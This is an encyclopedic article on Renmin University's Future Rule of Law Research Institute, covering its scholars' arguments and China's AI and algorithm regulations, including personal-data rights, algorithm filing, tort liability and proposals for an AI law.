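# Renmin University's Future Rule of Law Research Institute and Chinese AI legislation

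## What the institute is and which rules it studies

The Future Rule of Law Research Institute (中国人民大学未来法治研究院) is a research body of Renmin University of China Law School in Beijing. Its scholars study how law should govern data, algorithms and artificial intelligence. Three of them, Ding Xiaodong, Zhang Jiyu and Guo Rui, have written on questions that Chinese lawmakers are also considering. One is what a company owes a person after an automated decision about them, such as a price, ranking or credit assessment that a computer system produces from data. Another is whether China needs a comprehensive AI law, a single national statute covering all AI. China has no such statute and instead governs AI through laws on data and network security and a growing set of narrower rules for particular services.

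### Names, people and place in the university

The institute's Chinese name combines *weilai* ("future") with *fazhi*, the usual term for the rule of law. In English it is called the Law and Technology Institute, or sometimes the Institute of Law and Technology. Its Chinese-language website has the initials LTI in its address.

The institute was founded no later than October 2017. That month, Singapore Management University's law school held a conference on the internet of things, smart contracts (agreements that a computer program carries out) and intelligent machines. Zhang Jiyu and Zhang Wenke (2017) reported in *Future of law conference* that the invited guests included Zhang Jiyu herself and Ding Xiaodong, both associate professors from the "Law and Technology Institute of Renmin Law School".

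Ding was deputy director by June 2018, according to the programme of Indiana University Robert H. McKinney School of Law's *2018 International Forum for Law Students* (2018). At the forum, he commented on student papers about the legal status of AI, online hate speech and digital trade. Zhang's position is less clear. By April 2026 she was a full professor, and Renmin University of China's *Unfair Competition Law in the Digital World* (2026) lists her as a panellist with only that title. Event notices often give only a speaker's main post, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

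Guo Rui's tie to the institute is best treated as historical unless a newer record turns up. An undated profile, Future Forum's *The Youth Council (Honorary)*, lists him as an associate professor of law at Renmin, a researcher at the institute and director of a Center for Social Responsibility and Governance. A later biography, the Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies' *Rui Guo*, puts his Renmin professorship in the past tense and lists him as a visiting scholar at Harvard for 2024–25.

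The institute has also had at least one centre of its own, the Center for Global Law and Strategy. In December 2019, *The Regulatory Nature of Modern International Law* (He, Liu and Liu, 2019) listed Liu Yang, an assistant professor at the law school, as the centre's director. Three months later, *HLS Professor David W. Kennedy Discusses Global Governance in Renmin Law School* (Liu, 2020) listed him as a fellow of the institute, though he may still have been director of the centre. Both articles report lectures on international law and global governance, so the institute has included scholars whose subject is not technology.

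These bylines list the institute under the university, whereas Zhang and Zhang list it under the law school. The difference probably means little, because Chinese faculties often run institutes that carry the university's name.

### Lectures, a summit and a Blue Book

A lecture on financial technology on 20 December 2018 was typical of the institute's small events. The institute's website carried the notice, Renmin University of China's *未来法治研究、亚太法律前沿讲座预告* (2018, "Notice of a Lecture on Future Rule of Law Research and the Frontiers of Asia-Pacific Law"). The speaker, Hung-Yi Chen, was Asia-Pacific manager of a University of Cambridge research centre on alternative finance, which covers lending and fundraising outside the banks, much of it through online platforms. Chen had a doctorate in law from Nagoya and had trained officials at the central banks of Thailand and Jordan. A United Nations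 office had also commissioned a study he co-wrote on regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try a new product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply.

The institute's largest documented undertaking came a month earlier, on 25 November 2018, when it held a summit on the digital economy and the "future rule of law" with the JD Legal Research Institute, the legal research arm of the e-commerce company JD.com. Fang Mengru's *The first summit on 'digital economy and future rule of law'* (2019) describes the 2018 Blue Book of Rule of Law on Internet, which the two bodies released there. In Chinese usage, a blue book surveys a field and makes recommendations. This one had five parts, on e-commerce, data governance, competition between internet firms, artificial intelligence, and equality. Its sponsors argued that the digital economy had altered the commercial system of the industrial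 age, and that this called for new legal rules backed by the broadest consensus available.

The university and JD.com shared the work on the Blue Book at every level. Wang Liming, executive vice president of the university, chaired the drafting organisation together with Long Yu, JD.com's general counsel and head of human resources. Wang Yi, then dean of the law school, and Jiao Jiao, head of JD.com's legal department, led the drafting. JD.com runs one of China's largest online marketplaces, and the Blue Book covered e-commerce and competition and appeared weeks before the country's E-Commerce Law took effect on 1 January 2019. The Blue Book was therefore not a purely academic product, though joint authorship does not show that the company skewed the conclusions.

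Zhang Wenxian, a guest at the summit, also gave a speech explaining the phrase "future rule of law" in the institute's unusual Chinese name. Zhang is a vice president of the China Law Society, the official national association of legal scholars and practitioners. As Fang summarises the speech, future society will be smart, shared and full of risk, and lawyers should plan its legal order in advance.

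Much of the other AI activity at Renmin has different hosts and is easily mistaken for the institute's work. The law schools of Renmin and Indiana sponsored the 2018 student forum at which Ding spoke. An annual conference of the law schools of Geneva, Harvard, Renmin and Sydney took up AI in 2019, with sessions on robots, state responsibility and ethics, according to the University of Sydney's *AI and the future of law* (2019); Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence and the law* (2019) lists Geneva's law faculty as the organiser. In October 2025 the university hosted nearly 200 foreign guests from 37 countries and regions at a meeting of law deans that dealt partly with AI, according to Renmin University of China's *RUC holds 4th International Forum for Deans and Jurists* (2025).

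The forum on AI and dispute resolution of 17 May 2025 is the most likely to mislead, because its subject sounds close to the institute's. Renmin University of China's *The Forum on Artificial Intelligence and Dispute Resolution (2025)* (2025) lists the law school and the preparatory office of a new Legal Technology and Social Governance Laboratory as hosts, and a Hangzhou software company as co-organiser. The laboratory deals mostly with the use of AI in legal work. Speakers demonstrated a system for mediating small financial claims in bulk and another that assists judges at trial, and Yang Dong, by then dean of the law school, announced a large language model for foreign-related law.

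Individual careers also connect law and computer science at Renmin University of China. One researcher at its AI school has a first degree in automotive engineering and a doctorate in law, and has been a postdoctoral fellow under the computer scientist Ji-rong Wen since November 2022. This connects two schools but is not evidence about the institute.

### How China makes its rules

Statutes come from the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or more often from its Standing Committee. The Standing Committee meets about every two months and normally considers a bill at three sessions before voting. Regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below statutes. Administrative measures rank below those regulations and are binding rules that ministries and regulators issue, often jointly, under titles such as "measures" or "provisions". Most of the rules written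 specifically for AI services are administrative measures, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has led the writing of most of them.

A rule's rank limits the duties and penalties it can impose, so the choice between a comprehensive AI law and another set of measures has practical consequences. Under the Legislation Law, which sets out who may make which rules, a ministry may not reduce people's rights or add to their duties unless a statute or an act of the State Council gives it a basis. This is why administrative measures on AI open by citing parent statutes. The algorithm rules of 2022 provide for fines of at most 100,000 yuan on their own authority, while the Personal Information Protection Law, a statute, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of a company's turnover in the previous year for serious violations.

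Technical standards supply the detail. A few are mandatory. Most are formally voluntary, but companies follow them because regulators use them to judge compliance. For example, the generative AI measures of 2023 require providers to use lawful training data but do not define how clean a dataset has to be. By the end of that year, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had a draft standard for implementing the measures, which lawyers and company representatives debated at the University of Hong Kong's *Regulating Generative Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023). Under the version TC260 issued in February 2024, a provider should not collect data from a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful.

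Scholars' proposals have no legal force. Some, like the AI law drafts of 2023 and 2024, are divided into chapters and numbered articles, so foreign readers have good reason to check the title page before assuming one is a government bill.

### The rules in force

The Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021 and governs how companies and state bodies handle personal data. Its Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and forbids unreasonable differences in price or other terms between customers. If such a decision has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, that person may ask for an explanation and may refuse a decision made entirely by machine. Lawyers call the first of these the right to explanation, and Ding has given particular attention to how much it requires a company to reveal.

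The algorithm recommendation rules, in force since 1 March 2022, cover services that use algorithms to push, rank, filter or generate content, or to dispatch work such as deliveries. Providers must tell users that they use an algorithm and give them either an option that does not rely on their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. Later AI rules reuse this duty, called the algorithm filing.

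Seven ministries and regulators issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, which have been in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. A provider is responsible for the content as its producer, must respect intellectual property and personal data in training, and must keep the output in line with "core socialist values". If the service can shape public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm.

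The main addition to the rules in 2025 was labelling. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and online platforms have had to check for these labels. A mandatory national standard that took effect the same day specifies the technical form of the labels.

An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms and risk monitoring. It reads as a statement of policy, with little that a user could enforce in court. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft measures for AI companions, services that imitate a human personality. The measures include a reminder to take a break after two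 hours of continuous use.

### How scholars reach the drafters

China's Legislation Law allows a body drafting a specialised bill to involve experts in the work, or to commission the draft from scholars or from a teaching or research institution. It also provides for meetings at which experts appraise a bill, and for public comment.

Speakers' biographies from the University of Hong Kong conference describe academics' work on legislation and as government advisers. Xu Ke, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, has worked several times on internet rules for the legislature's legal committee and for the internet regulator. The English text credits him with helping to draft them, while the Chinese describes the work as drafting and *lunzheng*, the appraisal of a draft by experts, which can be a much lighter task. Xu is also deputy director of a Renmin research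 centre for financial technology and internet security, which is a different body from the institute. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University is a legal adviser to two ministries. Because speakers' biographies are meant to impress, they are better evidence that someone took part than of how much the person contributed.

Ministries also pay for research. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Openning Ceremony for the University of Oxford Student Visiting Program* (2024) reports that a law school in Wuhan held a seminar in June 2024 on a major science ministry project about AI legislation. Forums allow less formal contact. Peking University Law School's *Peking University Center for Digital Law and 2024 Peking University Digital Law* (2024), an account of a forum that discussed AI legislation, features Jiang Wei, a senior figure in the China Law Society who also advises the Supreme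 People's Court. A year later, Jiang unveiled the plaque of Renmin's new laboratory.

Of the institute's three scholars, Guo has the most specific record of official work, which is in standards. According to Future Forum, he sat on the AI subcommittee of the national committee for information technology standards, helped draft China's first white paper on AI standardisation in 2018, and led the drafting of a report on the ethical risks of AI in May 2019. Both are non-binding background documents for people who write standards. He did this work as an individual expert, and his profiles do not credit it to the institute.

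Institutional records can establish posts and events of this kind, but they cannot show that a scholar, let alone an institute, put a particular sentence into a law. That would take a drafter's own account, or at least a dated proposal precise enough to compare with the enacted text. The Blue Book, as Fang describes it, is too general for such a comparison. It urged lawmakers to break down information barriers and bridge the digital gap, and almost any later Chinese statute on data would fit that advice.

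## Ding Xiaodong on regulating algorithms, data and liability

In the translator's note to his Chinese version of the European Union's AI Act (2024), Ding Xiaodong lists a first degree in electronics and communications engineering from Sun Yat-sen University and law doctorates from Peking University and Yale. By then he was a full professor and still deputy director of the institute. He writes on algorithms, personal data, copyright, compensation for harm and AI legislation, and he usually returns to the idea that what the law demands of a technology should depend on who uses it, on whom, and in what line of activity. Lawyers call this scenario-based regulation. He argues for it under his own name, not on behalf of the institute.

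### Why the usual remedies misfire

In *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*, Ding (2022) defines an algorithm as a mechanism by which people and machines make decisions together. On this definition, an algorithm cannot be value-neutral, because people choose its goal and its data and act on its result. For example, when a delivery company uses a shortest-route formula to set riders' deadlines, it decides how much of the riders' safety to trade for the customer's time, even though the formula itself may favour nobody.

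Lawmakers have mostly relied on three remedies: making companies disclose their algorithms, giving individuals rights over their data, and banning discrimination. Ding keeps all three, but objects that lawmakers apply them mechanically, as if all algorithms were alike, and then find them unworkable or undesirable.

Ding has four objections to forcing companies to disclose their algorithms. Disclosure may be technically infeasible, since the developers of a complex model often cannot say why it produced a given output. It may be meaningless, because few people could make use of thousands of lines of code. Users may game a system once they know its rules, as sellers do when they learn what raises a product in search results. And it can infringe the company's intellectual property.

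Ding makes two arguments against data rights. The first is that individuals find them hard to exercise, because a person has to know that a company holds their data, work out what to ask for, follow it up, and then repeat this with every other company. The second is that if the law made these rights very strong and people did use them, big data and algorithms would struggle to operate effectively.

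Anti-discrimination rules face a different problem because some of the discrimination comes from people and leaves traces in the data. Ding also does not believe that a system can be fully neutral about a person's status. A lender that deletes the field for sex still has occupation, shopping history and address, which carry some of the same information. A completely impartial rule would still leave existing inequality in place, and Ding doubts that a ban on algorithmic discrimination can bring about social equality.

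He traces all of this to neglect of the scenario in which an algorithm is used. An algorithm's character depends on who uses it, whom or what it is applied to, and the field. He therefore wants regulators to work case by case towards accountable algorithms, and to write specific rules on disclosure, data rights and discrimination only within that framework.

These objections rest on different kinds of support. Whether a duty to publish source code conflicts with trade secret law is a doctrinal question. Arguments from statutes, cases and principles can show that a rule is inconsistent or has no legal basis. Whether users would game a published algorithm, and how badly, is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a search ranking, where sellers have a strong incentive to try, and a medical triage system. Ding's claim that people find data rights hard to use could also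 be tested, by counting the requests companies receive and tracking their outcomes.

In *The Foundation and Expansion of Digital Law Research in China*, a review of research from 2018 to 2023, Song and Zhao (2024) see this weakness across the whole field. They write that scholars who analyse legal questions without a grounding in economics or computer science produce fragmented work and sometimes clear misjudgements. Ding's engineering degree gives him some protection on the computing side, but the measurements are still missing.

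### An illustration: two prices for one hotel room

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Ding. A travel platform offers the same room for the same night to two customers at the same moment. Ms Li, who has booked through the platform for years, sees 600 yuan. Mr Chen, who is new, sees 520. Chinese consumers call this "big data swindling", and many of them dislike it. Wang, in *Shutting Algorithms into a Legal Cage*, an essay by another Renmin legal scholar, cites a November 2020 newspaper survey in which 73 per cent of respondents opposed the practice. (That measures resentment. It does not tell us how often platforms do it or how much customers lose.)

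Suppose Ms Li relies on disclosure, and the platform tells her that prices reflect demand, booking history and available promotions. This is true but barely helps her, because she cannot tell which factor cost her 80 yuan. If the platform published the exact formula, she would need an expert to read it, competitors could copy it, and regular customers would learn to open new accounts.

Ms Li's data rights help her somewhat more. According to the CSIS translation of Wang's essay, users can switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels a platform has attached to them. Ms Li can do both, but she first has to suspect that something is wrong, and most customers never see anyone else's screen. Switching off personalisation also does not entitle her to Mr Chen's price, and the standard price could be 600 yuan or 620.

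That leaves the ban on unreasonable differences in price, which fits her complaint best, but the word "unreasonable" is hard to apply. Most people would call it unfair if the platform charged Ms Li more because it had calculated that loyal customers do not shop around. But if Mr Chen simply received a new-customer coupon, a strict ban would abolish the coupon, and Ms Li would still pay 600. The drafters of the algorithm rules faced a similar problem. Wang reports that their consultation draft prohibited "discriminatory or biased user labels" and that the final text dropped the phrase. She approves of the change because she thinks the words were too broad and elastic to apply.

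Under Ding's approach, the regulator would first consider who is using the algorithm and what they are selling, distinguishing a dominant platform with millions of customers from a family hotel with a spreadsheet, and a hotel room from a loan or a medicine. The platform might have to state in plain words whether booking history affects the price, and keep records that let an inspector compare prices across many customers and find patterns that no single customer could. A lender might have to do more, such as give individual reasons and provide a human review.

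This is more sensible than any of the three remedies alone, but neither Ms Li nor the platform can easily predict what she is owed until a regulator has dealt with hotel bookings in particular. Case-by-case regulation also needs an authority with enough staff and technical skill to handle the cases. Much of Ding's argument depends on whether China's regulators have that capacity, which is an empirical question.

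Regulators have already written rules of this kind for one setting. After a 2020 magazine article on delivery riders caused public anger, the food delivery company Meituan replaced its fixed predicted delivery time with a more flexible window. The 2022 algorithm rules then included a provision on pay, rest and working time for platforms that dispatch work. This example, which Wang recounts, fits Ding's argument well, because under a general duty of transparency the riders would have learned how the system was putting pressure on them but would not have gained any more time.

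### What an explanation is for

If full disclosure often fails, the right to explanation needs a purpose other than revealing how the algorithm works. In a 2022 Chinese-language article on trust and automated decisions in the journal *China Legal Science*, Ding bases the right on trust between the person and the company, whereas other accounts base it on the individual's control over the algorithm. How much a company must explain, and when, can then depend on the industry and on what is at stake for the person.

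Other scholars are more critical of algorithmic transparency than Ding, or more supportive of it. Shen Weiwei (2019), in *The Myth of the Principle of Algorithmic Transparency*, argues that transparency is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and that it should play only a supporting role to accountability after the event. An Jincheng (2023), in *A Layered Theory of Algorithmic Transparency*, disagrees on both points. An argues that transparency has value in itself because it restrains the power of those who run algorithms and protects human dignity. He also argues that explainable AI, the field that develops methods for interpreting models, has advanced quickly enough to make layered disclosure practical, with one kind of explanation for users and another for specialists.

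An's technical point bears directly on Ding's first objection, whose strength depends on the current state of the technology. Progress in the field does not fully answer the objection, since an explanation method may still produce a plausible account that does not match what the model did. But any claim that explanation is "technically infeasible" should specify the date and type of model it applies to.

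Trust is also hard to define as a goal. In *The Legal Nature of Algorithmic Trust*, Huang Weiwen (2025) separates a user's feeling of trust from the trustworthiness of the algorithm and from confidence in the institutions that govern it, and argues that the law protects none of the three. He sees algorithmic trust instead as a relationship in which the user entrusts something to the provider. A warm, fluent and empty message from customer service might increase Ms Li's feeling of trust, so a trust-based right to explanation would need some way to count that message as a failure.

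Courts have to apply the right in the meantime. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), writing from a district court in Shanghai, argue in *Judicial Development and Review of the Rules on Algorithmic Explanation* that the statutory clause is vague and that courts lack settled standards for reviewing explanations. They propose that a judge check in turn whether the decision had a major effect on the person, whether the content of the explanation was lawful and reasonable, whether it went deep enough for the scenario, and what civil liability follows if it did not. The third check is close to Ding's thinking and shows how courts could use scenario-based reasoning in an ordinary lawsuit, without a new regulator for every industry.

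### Personal information and data as a resource

Ding has long been sceptical of treating personal information as something each individual controls like property. In a 2018 article in the *Chinese Journal of Law*, he argued for protection closer to that of consumer law, which does not expect shoppers to negotiate the safety of what they buy, and for public regulation of the wider risks.

Ding still sees a role for rights. In the debate over "digital human rights", Song and Zhao place him between those who see a new generation of human rights and those who see only old rights in digital form. On this intermediate view, digital human rights have new content but develop from traditional ones. Song and Zhao also cite his work on data trading, which discusses the economist Kenneth Arrow's information paradox. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it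 has no need to pay. Ordinary property rights do not solve this problem, which is one reason declaring someone the owner of a dataset may not be enough to create a market in it.

Ding applies the same method to copyright. In *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright*, Ding (2024) asks whether the law should protect works generated by systems such as ChatGPT, and argues that the answer depends on how the law treats training data. If fair use lets AI companies train on copyrighted works without permission, the output should belong to the public domain, with some protection under unfair competition law or a special right. If they need permission, the companies should receive economic rights in what their systems produce.

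Ding wants lawmakers to drop the idea of the "romantic author", the lone genius whose personality copyright supposedly protects, and ask what each part of copyright is for. A rule about signing a work, for example, can reward reputation or warn the public. He would let AI companies sign the output in the first instance, and require a signature on works that pose a high public risk. The 2025 labelling rules are broader because they cover AI-generated content in general.

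### Compensation for harm at scale

Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, normally requires an injured person to show a loss, a wrongdoer at fault and a causal link between the two. In *From the Internet, Personal Information to Artificial Intelligence*, published in Renmin's journal *The Jurist*, Ding (2025) argues that this model developed around small-scale, deliberate wrongs that did not affect third parties. A punch is one example. Digital harm is often quite different, and Ding sorts it into four types.

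He calls the first type large-scale micro-torts, in which a company does a very small harm to a very large number of people. Large-scale convergent torts seem to be many minor acts that together cause serious harm, as when thousands of strangers each post one insult about the same person. Governance torts probably arise from the way a platform manages its users and their content. The last type, risk torts, covers harm that has not fully happened yet. For example, a leaked identity number raises the chance of fraud for years, but the victim may have no loss to prove today. The journal's English abstract leaves out this type, which may be the hardest for a court to handle.

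The American scholars McKenna and Hartzog (2026) make a related point in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*. They argue that scale can introduce new kinds of harm and benefit, and that lawmakers go wrong when they use the word to mean simply "more".

Ding derives three changes to tort law from these types. Courts should move from looking for subjective fault and causation to asking how best to allocate responsibility. They should aim at reasonable deterrence and prevention, whereas tort law has traditionally aimed to compensate for losses. They should also protect the welfare of the group as well as the individual who sues. Together, these changes would make tort law serve some of the functions of public regulation.

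An invented example shows why he wants this. Suppose a platform overcharges 10 million customers by 2 yuan each and gains 20 million yuan. Hardly anyone sues over 2 yuan. If one customer in 10,000 does, the platform pays 1,000 people a total of 2,000 yuan and keeps the rest, so it isn't deterred even though every claimant is fully compensated. For liability alone to remove the profit, each of the 1,000 claimants would have to receive 20,000 yuan, a windfall few judges would be happy to award. One solution is a single action on behalf of everyone, and Chinese law already allows prosecutors and certain organisations to sue when a company's handling of personal information harms many people.

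Allocating responsibility works in a similar way. The victim of a data leak can rarely prove which of several companies lost the record. A court that insists on strict proof of causation will dismiss the claim. If the court instead asks who could have prevented the leak at the lowest cost, it has a reason to put the burden on the companies.

Ding expects criticism from both outside and within tort law, and says he can refute both. The obvious objection from outside is that regulators are better placed than judges to set general policy, since they can inspect a whole industry rather than a single dispute. The objection from within is that tort law exists to put right a wrong between two parties, and that a defendant should not pay extra to improve everyone else's behaviour. Ding bases part of his answer on the Civil Code, China's main private-law statute. He reads its tort book as having a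 dual structure, with modern tort law already beside the traditional kind. Product liability and liability for pollution, for instance, do not depend on ordinary fault. If that reading is right, he is asking judges to develop something the legislature has already accepted.

The reading answers the objection that his theory is foreign to Chinese tort law, but it is not evidence that the theory would work. Companies might respond to heavier liability by improving their security, or they might buy insurance and raise prices while leaving their security unchanged. Finding out would require comparing how firms behave before and after large judgments, or across sectors with different liability rules.

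Other scholars facing the same difficulties have kept closer to the traditional model. Mo Yangshen (2024), in *A Dynamic System Theory of Tort Protection for Personal Information*, would let judges weigh the elements of a claim against one another, so that one weak element need not defeat the claim. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, considers systems that produce false statements about real people. He would presume fault where the defendant infringes as a handler of personal information and require ordinary proof of fault in other cases. Zhu is closer to Ding than he first appears, because a presumption of fault also allocates responsibility, by requiring the company that knows what happened to explain it. But Zhu still bases liability on fault, so a developer who took proper care has a defence.

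### How China should legislate on AI

Ding is a critic of the EU's AI Act who has also translated it. His translation runs from the opening article on human-centred and trustworthy AI through the detailed duties for high-risk systems, and he posted it with an email address for corrections. Ding (2024), in *The Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Risk*, observes that the focus of AI law has shifted from whether machines will replace people to the risks they create. He then sets out why China should not simply follow the European approach.

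The Act addresses two kinds of danger, unsafe products and violations of fundamental rights, and divides AI uses into prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk. It adds special rules for generative AI and large models. Ding accepts that the classification is reasonable up to a point, but sees a tension within it. Engineers can test how often a braking system fails, but people can disagree about what fairness requires of a recruitment tool, so the same compliance procedure will not suit both. Ding also calls the risk levels unscientific and rigid, and the treatment of large models unreasonable. He attributes these problems to the attempt to regulate all AI risk uniformly.

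His alternative for China would place most of the duties on those who apply AI, or on the products that contain it, under the rules of the relevant industry. A hospital that uses a diagnostic model would answer under health law, and a bank under financial law. The state would regulate the companies that supply the underlying systems only on national security and major public safety, and leave the rest to self-regulation. He would also treat public authorities differently from businesses. Tort law would deal with harm caused by AI in the market after it occurs, so his proposal requires tort law that can deter.

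The two halves of this scheme can conflict. If a fault in one widely used model causes errors in a thousand hospitals and banks, the supplier can fix it once, while its customers may be unable to see it. Ding's test of sensible allocation would then point to the supplier, which he mostly wants to leave to self-regulation. Tort suits against suppliers could partly address this problem, but only after the harm has occurred, and only if courts accept the changes he proposes.

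Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), in *Paternalistic Control, Night-Watchman Oversight and Partner-Type Regulation*, describe the EU as a strict parent, the United States as a night watchman that leaves room for innovation, and China and Britain as acting more as partners of industry. Ding's model is close to their American type in relying on self-regulation and lawsuits for private companies, but it gives the state a considerably larger role by treating public bodies separately and making an exception for national security and public safety.

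Ding rejects a single scale of risk for everything, but he does not argue against an AI statute. He writes about what "China's artificial intelligence legislation" should contain, and a law could adopt his approach by stating a few common principles and leaving the duties to each sector. A science ministry project funded the article, which shows official interest in the subject but does not make his conclusions official.

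By 2024 many of his colleagues wanted to go further. In their introduction to *Artificial Intelligence Law*, a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues (2024), the journal's editors wrote that support for AI legislation was becoming the mainstream academic view, though scholars still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules. In *What Kind of Artificial Intelligence Law Does China Need?*, Zhang Linghan (2024) favours a statute modelled on the general part of a code, intended to promote development and leave room for later additions. In *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) would borrow from European experience but still adjust the rules by scenario, so favouring scenario-based rules does not by itself determine the form of the law.

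The most direct challenge to Ding's sectoral approach is a later article, *Reconstructing the Purpose of AI Legislation* (2026), by Wang Yi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (not the former Renmin dean whose name is spelled the same way in English). Wang argues that rules scattered across different branches of law leave some risks unregulated and regulate others twice, and calls for a dedicated AI law with trustworthiness as its central purpose. Ding can reply that a uniform statute would also fit some cases badly. Scholars could investigate which problem is worse in China by following a sample of AI products through the existing rules and recording where no authority was responsible and where several were.

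## Zhang Jiyu and Guo Rui on AI principles, ethics and the rules in force

In *Establishing the Concept and Mechanisms of Enabling AI Governance*, an article in *China Legal Science*, Zhang Jiyu (2024) writes that China urgently needs more capacity in technical innovation, risk control, company self-regulation, government supervision, public oversight and international cooperation. She concludes that the first task of AI governance is to improve the country's ability to develop safe and trustworthy AI, and calls this "enabling" governance. The byline lists the institute beside the law school, and projects of the science and education ministries funded the work, but the argument is her own.

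### Zhang's principles and the duties they imply

Zhang's two core principles are that governance should put people first and be oriented towards development. She derives four others from them, namely AI for good, "inclusive and prudent" supervision, agile governance and sustainable development. Most of these phrases are common in Chinese policy documents, so their importance depends on who would have to act differently because of them.

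*Analysis and Strategy of AI Ethical Problems*, a joint paper from three years earlier by Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu (2021), gives the fullest reasons for putting people first. Zhang Jiyu's co-authors are computer scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so some sentences may not be Zhang Jiyu's. They argue that the law should treat present-day AI as a tool and leave responsibility with people and companies, because bearing responsibility requires free will and AI has none, however human its behaviour looks. They cite the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. By their account, the sensors worked, but Uber had designed the system to ignore obstacles it classed as leaves or plastic bags so that passengers would have a smoother ride. Someone at the company had chosen how much safety to give up for comfort, and under a people-first rule the company would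 be responsible for that choice.

Inclusive and prudent supervision already has a legal basis. Article 55 of the State Council's regulation on the business environment, in force since 1 January 2020, requires officials to leave new technologies room to develop while ensuring quality and safety. Officials may not simply ban a new technology or leave it unsupervised. Zhang and her co-authors read this as an instruction to watch first and regulate where necessary. They add that where society has reached a firm consensus and put it into statute, as with personal safety or privacy, agencies and courts must enforce the law against AI companies like anyone else.

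This is the clearest statement of how Zhang weighs promotion against control. Development is the default, and existing legal rights limit it. Those rights offer little protection against harms that no statute yet describes, until lawmakers extend them. If a companion chatbot makes someone dependent on it, for example, that person may lose something important without being able to name a right that the company violated.

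Agile governance partly addresses this. The 2021 paper recommends starting with ethical guidelines and other non-binding rules, because AI moves faster than legislation and nobody can describe all its ethical risks in advance. In her 2024 article, Zhang adds supervision that changes with the technology and rewards companies for good conduct. She would also use such rewards to promote AI for good. The duty falls mainly on regulators, who would have to keep revising their rules and talking to companies. Sustainable development is harder to turn into a duty that anyone could breach.

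The joint paper also explains why Zhang's programme extends well beyond law. It contrasts two ways of thinking about AI governance. One sets AI against human rights and welfare and screens the technology for dangers. The other, which the paper argues for, treats AI as part of a system that includes its operators, the surrounding institutions and the law, any of which can change. If a diagnostic model makes a predictable mistake, for instance, a hospital can train its doctors to catch it while engineers work on the model. The paper therefore proposes not only regulation but also education for the public and for displaced workers, privacy-preserving techniques and clearer patent rules for algorithms.

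### Safe harbours and insurance

Zhang's most concrete proposals in 2024 were insurance for AI safety and a "safe harbour" suited to AI. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Internet law already has one for copyright, under which a platform can usually avoid paying damages for a user's upload if it did not know of the infringement and removes the work promptly after a complaint.

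Whether a safe harbour improves safety depends on its conditions. In an invented example, a company expects its chatbot to cause 3 million yuan of harm a year. An audit costing 1 million would reduce the harm to 1 million, and adding a better filter for 400,000 would reduce it to 200,000. If the company has to pay for all the harm, buying both is cheapest, at 1.6 million including the remaining harm. If the law grants a safe harbour to every company that passes the audit, the company stops at the audit and pays only 1 million, while its victims bear the remaining 1 million of harm.

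Companies also have no reason to enter the safe harbour unless they face real liability outside it. If only a tenth of the harm leads to a successful claim, the company in this example expects to pay 300,000 yuan if it does nothing, much less than the audit costs. Zhang's incentive therefore depends on solving the problem that Ding describes, where small harms to many people produce few lawsuits. Insurance could compensate victims of the harm that remains, and an insurer that charges careless companies more would give them a reason to improve. But insurers need data on past losses to set such prices, and they have little for new AI products.

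### Algorithm filing in practice

Algorithm filing comes closest to Zhang's idea of supervision among the duties already in force. It requires companies to examine their own systems and report to the regulator, and under the 2022 rules a company can launch a recommendation service before filing.

Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru, of the law firm Guantao, list four groups that must file in their practical guide to AI compliance: recommendation services; services that use "deep synthesis" to generate or alter text, images, audio or video; companies that supply deep synthesis technology; and generative AI services. The duty applies only if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, but the regulator's definition of this covers forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming and much else. Wang and Yang advise companies to read the definition broadly, because almost any service that offers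 information to the public might qualify.

The travel platform that showed Ms Li a room at 600 yuan and Mr Chen the same room at 520 probably has to file its algorithm with the regulator if it hosts reviews or live streams. It would submit its name, the algorithm's type and field of use, the self-assessment, and a description for publication. Once the regulator accepts the filing, the platform must display its filing number with a link to the published information.

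The regulator learns from this filing that the platform personalises its results, what the company says the algorithm is for, and which risks the company has noticed. It can compare the filing with those of similar platforms and hold the company to what it wrote if something goes wrong. The filing does not show that Ms Li paid 80 yuan more than Mr Chen. To find that out, an inspector would need the price records, or several test accounts searching for the same room at the same moment. Ms Li learns less than the regulator because she can read only the description that the company wrote for the public.

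The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, explained the purpose of filing in *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations* (2022), published two days after the rules took effect. The explainer describes filing as a flexible form of governance that serves to collect information, publish some of it, and encourage companies to govern themselves. It also acknowledges that the system needs further refinement, which it says should give equal weight to security and development.

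The CSIS translation credits this explainer to the regulator and names no individual, so the three functions are safest to cite as the regulator's. Zhang may have written it, but nothing confirms it. The language resembles hers, especially the phrase about building, governing and sharing together, which also guides the 2021 paper. But that paper takes the phrase from Xi Jinping, and hundreds of Chinese officials and scholars use it. Zhang's principles do suggest judging filing by whether it makes regulators and companies more capable. A self-assessment would meet that test if it led engineers to find and fix a fault, but not if the legal department just copied last year's form.

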